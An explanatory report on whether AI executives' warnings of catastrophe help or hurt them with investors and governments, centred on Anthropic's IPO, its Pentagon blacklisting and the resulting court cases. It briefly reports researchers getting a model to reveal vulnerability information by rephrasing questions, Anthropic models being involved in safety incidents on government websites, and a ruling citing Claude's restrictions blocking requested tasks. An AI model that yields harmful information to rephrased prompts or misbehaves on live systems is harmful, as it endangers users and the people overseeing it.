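No well-known survey covers whether a public warning of extinction makes venture capitalists or institutional investors more or less willing to invest. Surveys of professional investors tend to cover the risks AI poses to markets instead. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey of fund managers, about 45% named an AI bubble, meaning overpriced shares, as the biggest unlikely but serious risk to markets.

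Shareholder votes provide a little more evidence. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, more than a third of the votes supported a union proposal that the company report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines for it. The proposal concerned harms such as discrimination and job losses rather than existential risk, but the vote shows that many large investors want to know about the risks of AI even when management would rather not report them.

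Analysts also concentrated on more familiar problems before Anthropic's IPO. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, scored Anthropic on its governance and its dependence on suppliers of computing power. It gave governance an 8.0 but thought the S-1 could move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on who controlled the company. An investor who fears a catastrophe might reasonably care about control too, since the people who have it would decide whether to stop training a dangerous model.

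### Sutskever's billions

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is the best example of investors funding safety, or at least a founder who promised it. When the company raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, Reuters reported that it had about ten employees and a valuation of around $5 billion. In April 2025 it reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no product, and Sutskever did not plan to sell anything until the company had built a safe superintelligence.

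Its early investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in 2023 that the fear of AI risk had become a cult. The firm probably invested because it thought one of the world's best AI researchers might build something extremely valuable, not because it shared that fear.

Investors would evidently give billions to a prominent person leaving OpenAI whether or not safety was the main selling point. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for her company, Thinking Machines, in July 2025, also before it had released a product. The round, led by Andreessen Horowitz, valued the company at $12 billion. Murati had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but she presented her company as a maker of AI that people could understand and customise, not as a response to the danger. Sutskever's company got a higher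 valuation, though he was also a much more celebrated scientist.

### Does fear sell shares?

Alexander thinks the popular theory that AI companies warn of extinction to raise their share prices is clearly false, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb even if it were real.

Anthropic's S-1 mostly supports his view. If frightening investors helped sell shares, the company should have put its most frightening language in the S-1, which it wrote for prospective buyers. Instead, according to ABC News, it opened the filing by predicting that well-managed AI could help cure major diseases and speed up economic growth. The passage on existential risk was conditional, written in the passive voice, and surrounded by thousands of words about contracts and competitors. Anthropic had also told investors that its executives' statements could harm the company.

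Alexander may be too quick to dismiss the theory entirely. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by emphasising safety. Its claim to be careful with a powerful technology would make little sense if the technology weren't dangerous.

A warning can both attract and repel the same investor. It may convince them that the product is powerful, which raises the profit they expect if things go well. It may also convince them that regulation, lawsuits or an accident could ruin the company. Suppose that an investor initially sees a 5% chance of ruin and that a warning raises this to 10%. The expected profit without ruin would then have to rise by enough to make up the difference:

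*0.95 ÷ 0.90 − 1 ≈ 5.6%*

The shares would be worth more to this investor if the warning raised their profit forecast by 10%, but less if it raised the forecast by only 3%. An investor who had already used Claude for a year might learn nothing new about its power from a resignation post, and only worry more.

The shares recovered from below $83 in late November to about $120 on 4 December. The false rumour that AI had broken the encryption protecting online banking spread during that period, on 30 November, so the recovery could still be cited as evidence that fear attracts investors. But the research behind the rumour was also a sign of what AI could now do, and investors may have been responding to that ability. Another resignation like Coxon's would be a cleaner test, because it would warn of the danger without demonstrating anything new, and this time Anthropic would have a share price.

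## What have executives who warn lost or gained in politics?

Dario Amodei has lost goodwill in Washington by warning of catastrophe, but there is no public evidence that his warnings caused any of the federal measures against Anthropic. The harshest measures followed a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Other executives who have warned of catastrophe have much better relations with the same government. Anthropic signed an agreement with the White House in September 2026, seven months after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

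### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending public rules to serve a private company. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

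Amodei replied a week later, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its disclosure rules, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also listed policies on which Anthropic agreed with Trump, such as expanding the energy supply. Anthropic had opposed only one provision of the president's main budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

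The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, since a company that wanted to crush small competitors would be unlikely to ask the state to spare them. It doesn't answer the charge of fear-mongering. Amodei could have defended the warnings themselves, but he didn't mention extinction or catastrophe in his statement. He seems to have been trying to calm the White House, but the following January he published a long essay on the dangers of AI.

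### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the Pentagon asked Anthropic that autumn to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

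On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Two days later, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

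On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth then barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage a government system or hide something harmful in it.

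The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, or about 1.4% of the $7 billion annual rate of revenue that Amodei had reported in October. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it.

### Two courts disagree

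Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One covers sabotage by an "adversary" and the other sabotage by "any person", a much easier test to meet. Lin, in California, heard the challenges to the first designation, Trump's order and the ban on contractors. The challenge to the second designation went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. To prove illegal retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the law protected its speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had said nothing in public.

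Lin found that it had not proved this. Her evidence included the Pentagon's justification, a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the date on that memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with suspecting sabotage.

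The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to interfere with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. He cited restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude, which had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. He rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had acted over a refused contract term, "not based on the company's support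 for greater governmental regulation".

The wording of the two laws may help explain why one designation fell and the other survived, but it can't explain why the judges disagreed about the government's motive.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In three major cases since 2018, the court has reversed its own earlier rulings that favoured the executive branch.

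### Did the government punish Anthropic for its warnings?

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech about weapons and surveillance. Neither court found that the government had punished the company for saying that AI might end humanity.

The government's earlier treatment of Anthropic also suggests that the company's warnings were not the main cause. Amodei signed the statement on extinction in May 2023. The Pentagon later cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, awarded it the $200 million agreement, and identified no supply-chain risk until March 2026. The government argued in its defence that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years and that it acted only when Anthropic refused the contract terms.

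Some evidence, though, suggests that Anthropic's warnings contributed to how it was treated. Hegseth's post about the ban accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on existential risk. In a memo to staff that day, Amodei blamed the company's treatment partly on its support for AI regulation, its failure to support Trump, and its refusal to drop the two restrictions. He was guessing at other people's motives, and one hostile phrase from Hegseth doesn't prove him right. But officials who were already tired of Anthropic's warnings may have punished its refusal more harshly than they would have another company's.

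The punishment could also discourage unrelated warnings. An executive who sees a competitor blacklisted after it criticised the government over surveillance may say less about extinction too. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures threatened professional debate among the people who best understood the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse".

### The June export controls

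On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that the ban followed a complaint to the White House from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, whose researchers had found that Fable would reveal information about software vulnerabilities if they rephrased a question.

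Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability normal for any model that writes secure code. The government let both models return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

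If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government treated Anthropic more severely than it treated OpenAI. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion of unequal treatment by citing the export controls as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever". But the reported reason for the controls was a flaw in a product, and nobody has produced evidence that Amodei's warnings of catastrophe influenced the decision to impose them. At most, the warnings may have had an indirect effect, because officials who have heard for years that a company's technology could be catastrophic may take a report of a flaw in it more seriously.

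### The campaign against "doomerism"

The link to the warnings is much clearer in the political attacks of September 2026. Axios reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) that a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump was circulating in the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people behind the movement. The adviser also accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to their interest in animal welfare. Stanciuc reports that Trump himself attacked Amodei in a post that month, calling him a "perfect little angel".

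Amodei's opponents gave several reasons for targeting him, and only some concern AI risk. One source close to the administration said he embodied a "globalist approach to innovation". Some in and around the White House thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety.

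Amodei has repeatedly denied belonging to the movement, and in 2025 Daniela Amodei said, "I don't identify with that terminology." Their denials don't fully rebut the memo, because Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety and the movement has long had ties to AI safety researchers. But those ties don't show that the warnings are false. Trump's supporters weren't the only hostile critics, as a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company also called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

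The memo had no legal force, and five days after Axios published its story, Amodei was at the White House with Trump. The story still mattered to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares. The next month, the company warned investors that regulators might single it out.

### "Please shut up"

By October the complaints covered the whole industry. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that even lawmakers and officials who favoured AI wished its leaders would "shut up and just build their products" safely. They said executives made an angry public harder to persuade by promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Another Republican senator, John Curtis, said it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans.

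Moreno would be satisfied if executives stopped talking about extinction, but that would not address Democrats' objections. Representative Ro Khanna accused chief executives like Sam Altman of asking the world to accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits, and said billionaires could not be trusted to keep people safe. Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money and its closeness to Trump.

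Administration officials were also angry with Anthropic for saying too little. When Amodei met Trump in late September, he didn't mention that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it finished its reviews. AI companies complained that the administration's process for reporting incidents was unclear.

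That complaint is more serious than the one about tone. A warning that models may escape human control is easier to dismiss when the executive giving it doesn't mention to the president that his own models have recently misbehaved on government websites. Anthropic may have had good reason to finish its reviews before reporting, but Amodei could have said at the meeting that the reviews were under way.

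A third complaint concerned a bill Anthropic had proposed that would have overridden state AI laws. The company had broadly opposed overriding them, but said it had always been willing to accept federal rules instead if those were rigorous enough. The bill also defined a catastrophe as an incident that causes at least 50 deaths. That threshold resembled the one already in SB 53, so the outrage over it was a little unfair. But one of Anthropic's senior policy officials then retracted parts of the bill, which increased the distrust.

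Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, called OpenAI's policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. OpenAI said it had engaged with both parties and with state governments across the country. Both companies were also targets of a developing Federal Trade Commission investigation.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Amodei is far from the only chief executive who has warned of catastrophe. The table compares him with three others.

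| Executive | Public warnings | Treatment by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction; called for slower progress in September 2026 | Pentagon blacklisting and export controls; joined the White House accord |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity in 2015; signed the 2023 statement; called for a slowdown in 2026 | Announced a data-centre project beside Trump in January 2025; Pentagon deal in February 2026; joined the accord |
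| Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX | Called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014; signed a letter in March 2023 seeking a six-month pause; called for a slowdown in 2026 | Led Trump's cost-cutting drive in 2025, then quarrelled with him over the budget; xAI won a Pentagon agreement; SpaceX joined the accord |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the 2023 statement; compared AI risk with climate change that October; called for a slowdown in 2026 | Knighted in Britain in 2024; Google won a Pentagon agreement and joined the accord |

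All four have warned of catastrophe, but the government blacklisted only Anthropic, so a warning alone does not bring sanctions. The most obvious difference is the contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that "have never raised" its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

The executives also differ in what they ask for. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that if AI went wrong "it can go quite wrong", and proposed an agency to license powerful models. The senators received him warmly, and one asked if he would be qualified to run it. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. In May 2025, with Trump in office, Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

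Support for regulation can't be the whole explanation either, since Musk publicly backed SB 1047 and was working for Trump a few months later. He had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump win. Hassabis is harder to compare with the others because he works for a much larger company that handles most of its own dealings with governments.

Amodei's reputation in Washington may now matter more than what he says. Curi and Caputo write that Altman, Hassabis and Musk also called for slower development that September, but people around Trump considered Amodei the chief spokesman for AI safety because of his earlier conflicts with the administration. If that is right, the Pentagon dispute made his warnings politically damaging, rather than the other way round.

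### What the warnings gained

In the spring and summer of 2023, politicians were inviting AI executives to meetings and hearings while those executives were publicly warning about AI. Altman testified to the Senate two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in the same month. In July Amodei told senators that AI might help people make biological weapons within two to three years. Anthropic was then a small company with far fewer customers than OpenAI, so its expertise on AI's dangers may have helped it get politicians' attention.

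It is less clear that warnings bring access today. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) lists six companies carrying out the White House accord of 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been promoting a more optimistic message about AI. The White House evidently wanted the largest companies, whatever they said about extinction. Anthropic's participation showed that neither the blacklisting nor the memo had shut it out.

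Anthropic has had more success influencing state laws. The senator who wrote SB 1047 amended it in 2024 after Anthropic proposed changes, though the governor vetoed it. SB 53, whose exemption for smaller companies resembles Anthropic's early proposal, became law a year later. These are gains, but lobbyists for companies that never mention extinction also get bills changed.

Federal legislation has moved more slowly. Three days after Amodei's September essay, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. Some on the left distrusted the executives' request. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, and that Congress could rely on existing laws. Senators did begin negotiating a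 safety bill, and New York's city council invited Coxon to testify, but the Hugging Face break-in may have prompted both as much as any executive's warning did.

Amodei's best claim to have influenced federal policy is the accord's provision for outside auditors, which resembles the first part of the plan in his September essay. By December the six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Pachocki had also suggested a role for auditors, so Amodei can claim only part of the credit. The agreement is voluntary, and auditors hired by the companies may get much less access than Amodei proposed.
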